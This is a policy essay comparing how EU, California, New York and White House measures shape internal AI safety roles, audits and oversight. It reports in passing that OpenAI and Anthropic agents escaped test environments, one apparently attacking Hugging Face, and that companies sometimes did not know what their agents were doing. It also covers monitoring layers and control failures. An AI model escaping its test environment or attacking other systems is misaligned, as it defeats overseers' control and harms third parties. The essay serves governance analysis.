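The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Mondaq article lists questions about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, and that the AI Office has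 launched a whistleblower tool. Safety staff can use it to contact the regulator without going through their managers.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

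None of the questions described in these accounts is about the rank or resources of safety staff. It is reasonable to ask about incidents first, because they show where a company's controls failed. The obvious next questions are who received the first alarm, whether that person could stop the test, and whether anyone had asked for better monitoring beforehand. The answers would help explain why OpenAI did not monitor all its agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

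It is unclear whether the Commission can require answers about tests. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt it applies to these incidents. A Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. If the experts are right, the law is weakest during testing, when safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had their most serious failures of 2026.

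### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, listed as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AI policy database AGORA, requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

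The framework must cover ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law does not require a safety officer, let alone one with a particular rank or budget. A company that wrote that a committee of managers meets twice a year would have described a governance practice.

However, the company must comply with its own framework, so its description of a safety role is binding. If the framework states that a safety officer must approve every release, and the company releases a model without that approval, it has broken state law. The company may change the framework, but it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. If it took a power away from the safety officer, it would at least have to defend that change in public.

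If SB 53 had been in force in 2023 and OpenAI had put its compute pledge to the Superalignment team in such a framework, the company would have had to keep the pledge or publicly justify dropping it. But OpenAI made the pledge in an announcement, which the duty to comply with the framework would not cover. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI never intended to provide the compute. The duty to comply with the framework may also lead a company's lawyers to advise it to promise less.

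The law forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. It defines these employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general and to a manager with authority over the employee, so an employee can be protected without going outside the company. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, without names. To be protected, an engineer who is her team's part-time safety contact might have to show that assessing these risks is one of her responsibilities, which would be much easier with a written mandate.

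SB 53 also creates regular work for safety staff. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Whoever prepares the summary has a good reason to ask research teams how they are using the newest model.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer "institutes internal governance practices", as quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A specialist quoted there expects companies to redact these frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports, so the public may see little of the part about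 roles. The final act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts Illinois's SB 315, which mandates safety audits, with laws elsewhere that require plans and incident reports. An audit can show whether an existing safety role works, provided the auditor examines dates, staffing and rejected advice as well as test results, but it does not create such a role. In October 2026 California enacted laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient one.

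### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page agreement is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

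It calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and prevents them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them too, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything.

This resembles the three lines model, but the internal team does two jobs that the model keeps separate. It checks the controls, as auditors would, and also has to ensure that the company fixes any problems, which the model assigns to managers. A team that has helped to repair a safeguard is not the best judge of whether the repair worked, though the outside auditor partly makes up for this. The signatories also did not promise to keep the team separate from research, a separation that the EU's Code recommends for the executive who monitors risk.

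The accord says companies should "empower" the team but does not specify any powers. Suppose the team discovers that a network filter has failed in one group's test environment, and the head of research wants to finish the current tests before repairing it. If the team has the right to stop the tests, it can prevent a month of risk. Otherwise, it can only report the problem to the board's committee, which may not meet again until after the tests have ended.

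The reporting line to the board is the most useful condition in the accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. If a manager calls a failure minor and the internal auditors disagree, the directors can compare the two accounts. Banks with a direct reporting line to the board also tended to do better in the financial crisis.

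Some signatories already had part of what they promised. OpenAI has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024, and Anthropic's board also has a safety committee. The accord would require more of xAI, judging by the Future of Life Institute's findings, so a new team or committee there would be better evidence that the accord had an effect than OpenAI's committee, which already existed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could clarify what "empower" means, for example by specifying that the team may suspend any test for 48 hours. However, Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating the pace of their work. Standards for an internal team's powers seem much less likely to harm competition than an agreement to delay products, but cautious lawyers may treat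 them alike.

The accord leaves open whether governments should eventually turn its measures into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

### Internal audit and oversight of internal use

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposed an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. The team would look for safety practices that do not work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. It would also take reports from whistleblowers, which would be useful at Anthropic, where reports of a suspected breach of the safety policy often go to the officer in charge of implementing it.

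An auditor at OpenAI could compare the date the Safety Advisory Group received each set of test results with the date the company committed to launching, for each of the last ten releases. The auditor could then list every recommendation the chief executive rejected. This would answer most of outsiders' questions about the group, and the company could publish the totals without revealing how any model works.

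The article also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. The last limit may be the most serious at an AI developer, because someone who can tell whether a test for sabotage is too easy could probably earn more by building models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares using employees, who can see confidential code but depend on the company for their careers, with hiring outside firms, which are more independent but a greater security risk. A mixed team would be a sensible compromise. The paper also notes that frequent audits keep up better with fast-changing models but cause more disruption.

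Another proposal deals with models that a company uses before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, recommended a dedicated team for internal deployment and a board to oversee it. The board could decide, for example, which employees may use a new model and whether its agents may change the company's code.

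The incidents of 2026 make this proposal more convincing because they happened before release. Choosing the board's members is difficult because researchers best understand how they use a new model, but they are also the people a restriction would slow down. If they held most of the seats, the board would have the same weakness that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have now.

### Exact requirements or general duties

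Lawmakers have mostly avoided numbers. They require "appropriate" resources or "governance practices" and leave the rest to the company.

An exact requirement is easier to check than a vague one. A regulator can establish whether a safety officer also runs research, or whether a team received 5 per cent of the compute, but reasonable people may disagree about whether the team's resources were "appropriate". The person in the role can also cite an exact figure in a budget meeting. Organisations can still ignore exact requirements, as South African departments did with the recommended rank for gender focal persons.

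The argument against numerical minimums in law is that companies differ and their needs change quickly. A company that trains one large model a year needs a different safety team from one that releases a model every week. Lawmakers in 2023 could hardly have predicted how much compute OpenAI would use in 2026 to monitor its agents, and a legal minimum of 5 per cent would have given the company a defensible reason to use no more than that.

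A numerical requirement can also become a formality, as with the UN's 20 per cent of working time, which several people may share. General duties can become formalities too, because companies can copy each other's wording. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy based mainly on the EU's Code, with sections on responsibilities and resources. It will save conscientious companies a lot of work, but a careless company could adopt the text without appointing anyone.

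The argument against exact requirements applies much more to quantities than to structure. A small developer may need less safety compute than Google, but in both companies a person who leads research is badly placed to check it. A ban on dismissing a safety officer for an objection and a duty to record why management rejected her advice also make sense at both. Lawmakers could write exact rules on all three points without knowing anything about the next generation of models, although a very small company might need an exemption from having separate people lead research and check it.

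A law could require each developer to set its own figures for the time, staff and compute given to safety roles, publish them and keep to them. SB 53 already requires developers to comply with their frameworks and explain changes, so it would only need to add that the frameworks must include these figures. Some companies would choose low figures, but customers, employees and regulators could compare them, which they can't do now because the companies publish none.

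### What each text fixes

The table compares the formal conditions each text sets for roles inside the company. It leaves out Illinois, which requires audits instead.

| Condition | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Executives, a board committee and an assurance provider | Company decides | Company decides | Internal team and board committee |
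| Rank | Executive management for the person who monitors risk | Not set | Not set | Not set for the team |
| Mandate | Support, monitor and assess risk management | Company describes its governance practices | Company describes its governance practices | Check controls and ensure that problems are fixed |
| Protected time | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Dedicated budget | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute | Not set | Not set | Not set |
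| Access to information | "Appropriate" access | Not set | Not set | Board committee receives reports |
| Decision right | Not set | Not set | Not set | Team is "empowered", without stated powers |
| Protection | No retaliation, as an example of good culture | No retaliation against covered employees who report serious dangers or breaches | Not set | Not set |
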